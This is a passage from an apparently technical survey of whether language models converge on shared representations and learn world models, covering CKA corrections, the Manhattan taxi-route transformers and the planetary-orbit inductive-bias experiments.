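The hypothesis had to be revised in February 2026, when Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which builds a table for each model of how similar each item is to every other item, then compares the two tables as a whole, much as a correlation compares two lists.

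Larger models can look more alike by chance, partly because of their width, the number of entries in an activation. When a space has many more dimensions than there are items, unrelated vectors in it are nearly all at right angles to one another. Each item then resembles only itself in both models, so their tables of similarities between items look alike. Depth adds to the problem because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance results tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

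To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture was paired with an unrelated one. They repeated the whole comparison on the shuffled data, including the search for the best pair of layers, and did this many times to see which scores arise by chance. They set a threshold τ that chance results exceed only about 5 per cent of the time, and rescaled the original score s:

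corrected score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. A score below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and other measures of overall layout also lost most of their correlation with capability. The overlap between near neighbours remained correlated with capability at about 0.85, but the distances between those neighbours did not match across models. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which things are close to which, but not on one overall layout.

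### Links without distances

Besides differing in scale, the two kinds of measure use different information. Near-neighbour overlap depends only on which items are linked, while CKA depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated these two differences by using a global measure that does not compare distances. It counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items.

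After the same correction, agreement on these links also generally rose with model size. The researchers then gave a shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two models. They weighted each shared link by exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)| / τ), using rescaled lengths. A smaller τ penalizes the same difference more.

| Tolerance τ | Credit if lengths differ by 10% | Near-neighbour score kept | Spanning-tree score kept |
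|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | under 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, because the weights can only reduce them. The increase with model size also flattened, for both the near neighbours and the tree, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

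The global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the links the trees shared, so the global measure mostly repeated the local one. The trees also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but the study did not establish that this overlap changed with model size.

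Shi and colleagues also question whether the global trend in CKA vanished. CKA's chance level depends on how many dimensions the activations effectively use. With 1,024 items, it is about 0.1 if both models use 102 dimensions and about 0.5 if both use 512. Searching for the best match on shuffled data tends to pick the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the two models match best. If that chance level grows quickly with model size, the correction can remove or reverse a real trend. In the first LLaMA family, it turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When the researchers compared layers chosen in advance, from the middle or the end of each model, the trend kept its direction. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge on an overall layout.

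### Agreement on broad categories

The near-neighbour result weakens in larger collections. Among only 1,024 varied pictures, the ten nearest to a picture of a car may be other vehicles because there is nothing closer. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be captions about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

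Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement between vision and language models at least partly to the test becoming finer, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer among 15 million items than among 1,024. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so models of the same kind agree on fine distinctions that vision and language models don't share. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of a fixed number, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of model mainly share a division into broad categories.

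Agreement between language and vision models improved with more detailed captions only until the captions reached about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text can't explain the whole gap. The link between capability and agreement also weakened in newer models. Across 55 language models, it partly continued when the researchers measured capability by text prediction or common sense. When they used tests of knowledge and reasoning, stronger recent models no longer agreed more with the vision models.

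### Sudden abilities and gradual changes

Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow, which might suggest that a new representation has formed. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and argued that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted them. Their examples included arithmetic, where scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

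Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. For example, a test might count a ten-token answer as correct only if all ten tokens are right. If the model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it almost never gets a point. Its success rate rises to 11 per cent when it gets 80 per cent of tokens right, to 35 per cent when it gets 90 per cent right, and to 90 per cent when it gets 99 per cent right. A steady improvement in each token can therefore look like a sudden new ability. With scores that gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

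Huh and colleagues found a similar contrast. As language models came to agree more with a vision model, their scores on a common-sense test rose in a straight line, while their scores on mathematical word problems stayed low and then rose sharply. The measure of similarity was the same in both cases, so a sudden rise in a score is poor evidence that the representation changed suddenly. A smooth rise doesn't show that the representation changed gradually either, because the score averages over many tokens and could hide an abrupt change in how the model handles a few of them. In An and colleagues' experiments, models memorised examples before they learned the abstract rule, so the way a model solves a task can change during training. To find out whether a representation forms suddenly as models grow, researchers would have to measure activations in models of several sizes.

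### What a capable agent must know

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues published a theorem that connects capability with accuracy more directly. They proved that an agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that this model can be worked out from the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other, and that the environment's rules don't change over time. It also requires the agent's chance of success to be close to the best possible for every goal up to a certain length.

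The proof infers a model of the environment from the agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. A researcher lets the agent choose between two goals for the next 100 pulls: the door opens more than k times, or it opens at most k times. A capable agent chooses the more likely one. If it switches from the first goal to the second when k reaches about 70, its choices imply a probability of about 0.7. Repeating this for every state and action gives a full model of how the environment changes. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps in the goal, so agents that can handle longer goals must have more accurate models.

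The theorem gives no such guarantee for short-sighted agents, which optimize only for the immediate result of an action. The researchers prove that such an agent's choices need not be enough to infer how the environment works. A language model that only predicts the next token is not the kind of agent the theorem covers. A model that completes long tasks reliably comes closer, although it can't observe everything that matters and the world doesn't have a small, fixed set of states. The theorem concerns what an agent can do, not how many parameters it has, and it doesn't imply that a probe could find the world model in the activations.

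### More alike or more accurate

Similarity between models is weak evidence of accuracy. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the results on convergence fit a more modest claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. It adds that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. Shuffling the captions accounts for many of these, but it can't show whether the real matches reflect the world or habits of description shared by pictures and captions on the web.

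Accuracy has to be measured against something outside the models, and larger models have usually been more accurate by such measures, as with the coordinates of cities in Llama 2. Huh and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, in which the distances between colours in language models resembled those in human perception, and the resemblance was closer in larger models. The evidence that representations become more abstract is also fairly consistent across different kinds of test, including influence functions, transfer between artificial languages and features shared by English and Chinese. The evidence that all models are approaching the same representation is weaker, and for text and images it supports little more than agreement on broad categories.

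These gains depend on what the training text contains. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to make fewer false statements, but only if the training data describe the world fully enough. They also expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less and reproduce them more accurately. A larger model can therefore represent a common prejudice or a widespread mistake more precisely than a smaller one.

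## A model of Manhattan: near-perfect moves and a disputed map

A street map, like a game board, gives researchers a complete record to check a model against, but it describes a real place. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. The transformers almost never proposed an illegal turn, but the researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of one of these models and found an almost complete map.

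### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to explain why they distrust next-token accuracy. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only rule is that a full column can't take another disc. The state is the number of discs in each column. Suppose a model gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the state. On a board with 1,000 rows, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, and it is full in only one of these 1,001 cases. No column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3 per cent, of states. Every move is legal in those states, so the model predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of all states without using any information about the board.

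The researchers prove that a model with perfect next-token prediction, meaning that it accepts exactly the legal moves in every state, also accepts exactly the legal sequences. A nearly perfect score doesn't guarantee this, because two states can allow the same next move and differ only later. For example, a column with room for two discs and a column with room for three both accept a disc now, and they differ only at the third disc. For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest sequence that distinguishes them has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to distinguish them.

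### The compression and distinction tests

Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two tests that use longer continuations. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, like LR and RL for the walker on five cells, so whatever can follow one can also follow the other. The researchers sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first sequence, then check whether the model gives every move in them a probability above 1 per cent after the second. The pair fails if any move falls below that threshold. A low score means that the model is treating single states as if they were several different ones.

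The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states, such as the walker's cells 1 and 2. Two Ls in a row are possible from cell 2 but not from cell 1. The researchers collect the shortest continuations that are possible from one state but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the sequence that makes them possible and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of differences in the model's output that match real differences between the states. A model with low scores is treating different states as the same.

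Both tests use only the model's output probabilities, so researchers can apply them without knowing where or how a model might store a state.

### Three ways to learn a city

The map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street connections. Each training text named an origin and a destination, then listed moves, each in one of eight compass directions such as N or SE, and ended with a stop token. The texts contained no coordinates and didn't name the intersections along the way. To determine which moves were legal, a model had to compute the taxi's current intersection from the origin and the moves so far.

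The researchers built three sets of routes. For the first, they computed the shortest path between the start and end points of real taxi rides from 2014. For the second, they did the same on 50 versions of the map with random delays added to imitate traffic. For the third, they generated walks that started at random intersections and turned at random, and used the end of each walk as the destination.

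| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks | True map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million | – |
| Top predicted move is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% | – |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1 |

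By the usual standards, all three models had learned the city's street map. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes for new pairs of origin and destination were valid, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. The two models trained on shortest paths did much worse on the new tests. The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed the compression test half the time.

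That last figure depends heavily on the threshold. When the researchers rejected only moves with a probability below 0.01 per cent, the random-walk model scored 0.79 on compression and at least 0.97 on both distinction measures. With a threshold of 10 per cent, its compression score fell to 0.16. The shortest-path models' low distinction scores hardly changed, so the evidence against them is much stronger.

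The two Othello models that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained in 2022 also scored differently on the tests. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0. Vafa and colleagues then tried large language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement. But its compression score was only 0.21, because it often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected the same statement after an equivalent set.

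### A map with impossible streets

To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by each model's routes. They sampled 6,400 random origin-destination pairs and had the model produce a route for each. An algorithm then plotted the real intersections and joined them with real streets wherever a route allowed it. If a route contained a move that didn't exist, the algorithm added the false street that made the most subsequent moves legal.

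The map drawn from the random-walk model's routes had streets that left an intersection to the north-west but ended up to the east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. As a control, the researchers took valid routes and added random errors to as many of them as the model had got wrong. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they argued that random errors alone could not explain the flaws in the model's map.

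They also tested whether the models could handle detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The table shows the share of routes that stayed legal and reached the destination.

| Probability of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
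| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A driver with a map can recover from a closed road, but the shortest-path model failed on nearly a third of its routes when random detours replaced an average of one move in a hundred. The random-walk model continued to perform well until detours became very frequent. With detours on 75 per cent of moves, its success rate fell to 51 per cent when the researchers chose the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability, instead of a random one.

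### What the activations contain

A map drawn from a model's routes can look wrong either because the model learned the wrong streets or because it learned the right ones but lost track of its position. Beckmann and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and activations with 1,600 entries.

They computed a difference-in-means direction for each intersection by comparing the model's average activation there with its overall average. On new rides, they checked which intersection's average was closest to the current activation. At layer 18, this method identified the correct intersection at least nine times out of ten for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

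To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers placed the taxi one move from its destination, then edited the activation to match another intersection, from which the taxi would need a different move to head towards the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model chose the right move for the new location. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8 per cent of trials when the edit used the directions of random intersections.

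Streets were harder to test. In one experiment, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for an intersection, gave the model a move, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of the streets. In another, they used linear probes to predict the intersection that each legal move would lead to, including moves the taxi didn't make. The predictions were correct 89.2 per cent of the time at intersections left out of the probes' training. So the model holds most street connections, though neither figure shows that it holds all of them.

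The model keeps track of the taxi by building on its recent estimates of position. When the researchers removed position information from the activations for earlier moves, they could identify the current intersection only 15 per cent of the time on rides of about 30 moves, down from nearly 100 per cent. When they kept the last six positions, the figure was 92 per cent.

To choose among legal turns, the model uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a plane in activation space in which the angle encodes the bearing from the current intersection to the destination. When they set this angle to a bearing of their choice, the taxi's direction of travel over the next 12 moves was typically within about 18 degrees of it. When they removed the plane, the taxi still made legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, but its success rate in reaching destinations at least 18 moves away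 fell from 94 per cent to 23 per cent.

### How overlapping features lead to illegal moves

The model has a direction for each of 4,516 intersections, and 90 per cent of the variation among them fits into 244 dimensions. These directions are therefore in superposition. They overlap considerably, with an average angle of about 48 degrees (a cosine of 0.67) between each direction and its nearest neighbour.

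Suppose the activation has a strength of 450 along the direction for the taxi's true intersection. The neighbouring direction then reads about 300, even though the taxi isn't there. Noise would have to raise the neighbour's reading by about 150 for the two to match, and by more for the wrong intersection to read higher. If the strength drops to 240, the neighbour reads about 160 and the gap is only 80, so about half as much noise is enough. The model may then favour a move that is legal at the wrong intersection and illegal at the right one.

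The position signal was usually strong on the kind of ride the model had seen in training. A taxi that turns at random doesn't get far, so the typical training ride began only 9 moves from its destination. The random pairs that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map were typically 32 moves apart. The signal weakened sharply when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Only 0.1 per cent of positions in ordinary rides met both conditions, compared with 5.4 per cent in this stress test. Those 5.4 per cent accounted for 57 per cent of the rides that left the street network.

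Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves by the activations just before each one. They then removed the noise from the position directions, kept the signal for the true intersection, and measured how much the probability of an illegal move fell.

| Activations just before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| An intersection with an overlapping direction outweighs the true one | 25% | 80% |
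| The true intersection is strongest, but others add their own legal moves | 24% | 90% |
| The signal is so weak that an unrelated intersection outweighs it | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up and stop appears, together with strong noise | 16% | 74% |

In most of the rest, the model gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.1 per cent, but random sampling selected one anyway.

These errors are cases of misapplication, in which interference activates the representation of the wrong intersection. The detours had a similar effect. A single forced move did not measurably weaken the position signal, but a long series of them kept the taxi away from its destination and produced routes to which the model assigned very low probability. Both conditions weaken the signal.

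### What the compression test measured

The compression test is meant to show whether a model recognises that two routes have reached the same place. Beckmann and colleagues checked this directly for 146 pairs of routes. The activations identified the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test.

They found the cause by keeping the routes fixed and moving the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. Over the same range, illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. A distant destination requires a long continuation, during which the model is likely to lose track of its position. The score therefore depends on how hard the rest of the journey is as well as on whether the model has merged the two routes into one state.

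The test can also score a bad model too highly. Early in the training of a smaller model, the compression score reached 0.40 when fewer than 2 per cent of its rides under stress stayed on the streets. The model produced the same wrong continuations after both routes, which the test counts as agreement.

This is a fair objection to reading the score as a measure of the map, but the failures are still real. Vafa and colleagues define recovery of a world model by behaviour, requiring the model to accept every legal sequence and no others. The random-walk model still falls short of that definition, whatever its activations contain, but it easily meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's, which requires the state to be readable and to affect the output. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "world model" should mean. The rest is about what causes the errors, and the later study has much better evidence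 on that question because it changed the suspected cause and the errors became less frequent.

### Why intersections with the same exits lie close together

Most confusions between intersections did no harm, because the model tends to give similar directions to intersections with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues divided the intersections into 104 groups, each with its own set of legal moves. For 91 per cent of intersections, the direction was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. They call this affordance packing, after "affordance", the psychologist's term for an action a situation allows.

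Suppose the taxi is at a corner where it can go north or east. If noise activates another corner with the same options, the next move is still legal. When the model recovered from a slip, the wrong intersection typically had a cosine of 0.65 with the right one and the same legal moves. When a slip led to an illegal move, the typical cosine was 0.38 and the two intersections shared only a third of their legal moves. A harmless slip also gives the model a chance to correct itself, because its next estimate of position draws on several earlier ones.

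The arrangement probably arises because two intersections with the same exits require similar predictions, so a model can lower its loss by treating them alike before it can tell them apart. Baumgartner trained a model on random walks in a much smaller world, and in the model's late layers, grid cells with the same available moves also clustered together.

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues reported the same kind of grouping in a study of models' inductive biases and regarded it as a weakness. Beckmann and colleagues show that it can exist alongside an accurate map and make the model's moves more reliable. But the grouping only helps the model choose a legal next move. Two corners with the same exits may be at opposite ends of Manhattan, so grouping them would not help a model estimate the distance to the river.

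### Strengthening the position signal

If the model has a good map but fails to track its position on it, supplying the correct position should help. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by adding the direction representing the correct intersection to the activation at layer 11 after every move.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rides under stress with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides with adversarial detours that arrive | 63.1% | 71.9% |
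| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The share of rides with an illegal move fell by about two thirds, although the researchers had not taught the model anything about the streets. This strongly supports their explanation of those errors. The gain on detours was much smaller, and more than a quarter of those rides still failed. Either losing its position is not the only reason the model fails on detours, or a single addition at one layer doesn't fully restore that position.

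The experiment also helps identify the problem without offering a practical fix. The researchers computed the correct intersection from the true map and supplied it at every step. A working navigation system that could do the same would already have a map and wouldn't need the model's.

### The order in which the parts appeared

Beckmann and colleagues also trained a narrower model on the random walks and measured it during training. The table shows four of their checkpoints, by training step.

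| | 1,500 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection directions that give the exact set of legal moves | 87% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Error of the goal compass | 25° | 19° | 19° | 18° |
| Intersections identified at least nine times in ten | 9% | 71% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection read correctly by a probe | 21% | 59% | 75% | 83% |
| Rides under stress with no illegal move | 3% | 49% | 87% | 95% |
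| Rides with adversarial detours that arrive | 4% | 29% | 60% | 77% |

The model learned legal moves and a sense of direction first. After 1,500 training steps, it had sorted most intersections by their exits and had a usable sense of direction, but it could rarely identify its exact location. Nearly all its rides under stress left the streets at some point. Over the next tens of thousands of steps, it learned to identify single intersections, and its success on difficult rides rose as it did so. It was still getting better at learning where each street leads when training ended.

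The grouping by legal moves peaked at 98 per cent of intersections after 10,000 steps, then fell to 89 per cent as the directions within each group moved apart. This fits the idea that the model first merges intersections with the same exits and later separates them. However, the measurements come from a single training run, and a different model or city might show another order.

### How much depends on the training routes

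Beckmann and colleagues' defence applies to the random-walk model. When they ran the same measurements on the two models trained on shortest paths, the results largely supported the original conclusion.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least nine times in ten | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection read correctly by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
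| Typical error when steering the goal compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |
| Rides with adversarial detours that arrive | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

All three models represent the direction to the destination, which makes sense because every route has one. Only the random-walk model also has a detailed map. A model trained only on efficient routes can do well by heading in the right direction along familiar streets, and it has had little training on places an efficient route wouldn't go.

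The amount of data can't explain the whole difference. The model trained on noisy shortest paths has the same size and design as the random-walk model, and it processed more text, about 8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion, because it went through its routes five times. Baumgartner found a similar difference on small grids. The model trained on random walks predicted 98 per cent of steps correctly on a grid larger than any in its training, while one trained on shortest paths solved only 4 per cent of a set of straight-line routes on such a grid.

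The figure of 12.7 per cent may understate what the shortest-path model represents. It comes from comparing averages, and a trained probe was far more accurate on this model, at 92 per cent against 54 per cent for the averages. However, when the researchers used the probe's directions to move the taxi, they succeeded in only about a fifth of trials, compared with about a third for the averages. The model's activations contain the taxi's position, but largely in a form that doesn't control its next move.

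Changing the training objective has helped less than changing the routes. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on the shortest paths to predict up to eight moves ahead. Some versions were also trained to predict their own later activations. The compression score rose from 0.11 to at most 0.14. With a detour at one move in a hundred, the share of valid routes rose from 69 to 73 per cent, although a probe could read the taxi's position at least 93 per cent of the time in every version.

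On the random walks, longer training made a clear difference. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that the original model's single pass through the data was too short for performance to level off. They trained a narrower model for six passes, and a second one that was also trained to predict its own next activation from the current one and the next move. With random detours three quarters of the time, these models completed 85 and 95 per cent of their routes, and their compression scores were 0.65 and 0.71. But Teoh and colleagues had limited the tests to destinations within 50 moves. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original compression test on the same two models, the scores were 0.52 and 0.56, close to the old model's 0.52. The new models still lost their position less often, in 0.6 and 0.2 per cent of steps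 under stress compared with 1.5 per cent for the old one.

A model can therefore have a sound map and still behave unsafely. When the random-walk model was under stress, Beckmann and colleagues could still read the taxi's current intersection from its activations 99 per cent of the time, yet about one ride in twelve included a turn into a street that doesn't exist. A developer who checked only whether the model represents the city would have found little wrong. A developer who tested it on typical rides would also have found little wrong, because most of the failures required a long journey and a distant destination together, and typical rides almost never have both.

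## Planetary orbits: accurate predictions from the wrong laws

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Newton's law of gravitation gives the same orbits, and it also applies to cannonballs and tides. A model that predicts orbits accurately might have learned something like Newton's law or only something like Kepler's. The tests on the Manhattan models were similarly limited, because they measured how well the models did the task they were trained on, producing routes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked instead at what a model learns when it is given a new task.

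### Testing a model by what it learns next

A handful of examples fits many rules, so every learner must prefer some rules to others. This preference is its inductive bias. A model that has learned to track the state of a system should prefer rules that depend on that state.

To test this, Vafa and colleagues start with a model that predicts sequences well. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to predict the labels of 100 sequences. They repeat this 100 times with new labels, starting from the original model each time, and collect each copy's guesses on other sequences. They don't mark the guesses right or wrong, because the examples may not have settled the answer. They check only which sequences get the same guess:

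R-IB = P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

Here φ(x) is the state that sequence x leads to, m(x) is a fine-tuned copy's guess for x, and P is the share of cases over many pairs of sequences and all the copies. R-IB measures how often the guesses agree when two sequences lead to the same state. D-IB measures how often they differ when the states differ. A low R-IB is a sign of splitting, and a low D-IB is a sign of merging. A model that always guessed 1 would get a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB, so the test needs both.

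Suppose researchers take a model of the walker on five cells and fine-tune four copies of it, each on its own set of random labels. LR and RL both lead to cell 2, and L leads to cell 1.

| Copy | Guess after LR | Guess after RL | Guess after L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The guesses for LR and RL agree in three of the four copies, so R-IB for this pair is 0.75. The guesses for LR and L differ in two of the four, so D-IB is 0.5. A perfect learner would also average 0.5 on D-IB, because two states get different random labels only half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 means the model is uninformative.

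The test depends only on which states are equal, so it doesn't matter whether a model stores Othello discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours", a difference that made the first linear probes' results misleading. Researchers still have to propose a state to test for.

### Forces that follow no law

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded every body's position at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins spanning 100 astronomical units (AU; one AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun) and gave each bin its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of these records. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming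 that the planets stayed still.

In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Two solar systems almost never share the same state, so the researchers adapted the test. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the state, and compared its guesses with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The oracle gave similar answers for similar states, but the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

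They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which has magnitude

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, and r is the distance between them. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces. The predictions for the rest were poor, and many of the arrows pointed away from the correct direction.

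Next they fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions for five samples of systems, and got a different formula each time. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Another was proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), which would make gravity alternate between pulling and pushing as the distance grew. When they repeated the search on the oracle's predictions, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

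The varying formulas show that the transformer's predictions don't follow any one simple law, not that it contains five laws of gravity. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find for any set of numbers, including noisy ones, and all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model. One possible objection is that a light planet barely moves its star, so it is hard to infer the planet's mass from their positions. The researchers partly addressed this by including two labelled points from every test system, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the results were nearly the same.

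The paper includes a small test of three general-purpose language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, they listed 450 positions of a planet, gave the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor, and none of the formulas fitted to the answers included distance. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. The models had certainly read about Newton's law, so the test measured whether they would recognise where it applied, rather than whether a model can learn the law from orbits.

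### Grouping states by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the original version of the test on Othello and on a walker much like the one on five cells, except that it could also stay in place and never pushed against a wall. For every model they trained to predict moves, the top prediction was legal at least 99 per cent of the time. The table compares transformers with the LSTM and Mamba-2, two designs that carry information forward in a fixed-size memory. "Untrained" means that fine-tuning started from random weights.

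| | Line R-IB | Line D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The models scored well when the line had two or three cells, but less well as the line grew longer. With five cells, the transformer scored lowest of the trained models. Learning to predict moves made it better at treating equal states alike, but slightly worse at telling different states apart. In Othello, the same training did not improve the first ability and clearly reduced the second.

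Training still helped the models with new tasks. The researchers also fine-tuned them to judge properties of the Othello board, such as whether it held more black discs or more white ones. On that task, the transformer that had already learned to predict moves was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the one without that training. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better scores on the inductive-bias test also did better on such tasks. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97, but they are based on only a few model designs. The Othello scores come from 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders, so they cover only a small part of the game.

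To find out what the models were doing instead of tracking the state, the researchers split D-IB into one score for pairs of different states with the same legal next moves and another for pairs with different legal moves. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on the first and 0.63 on the second. Every other design also had more trouble separating states with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructed board often had discs of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the same moves as the true one.

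The walker example shows why training can leave such a grouping in place. Merging cells 1, 2 and 3 causes no errors until a later move, and by then a transformer can recompute the position from all the earlier moves. The grouping therefore doesn't increase the training loss.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes the model to report the number of steps to the right-hand wall. The answer is 3 from cell 1 and 1 from cell 3. If the activation is the same for both cells, the model's best single answer is 2, which is wrong for both. Fine-tuning may eventually teach the model to separate the cells, but this takes more examples than it would for a model that already separated them.

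A model can represent the full state in some of its layers and still rely on a cruder grouping when it learns something new from a few examples. These results are therefore compatible with the earlier probes that found almost the whole board in Othello-GPT, and with the later discovery of a detailed map in the Manhattan model, which also grouped intersections by their legal moves.

### Seven thousand unrelated numbers

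*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) argued that much of the failure on orbits came from giving the model positions as tokens, each standing for a bin. The tokens' vectors are random before training, so those for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The model has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

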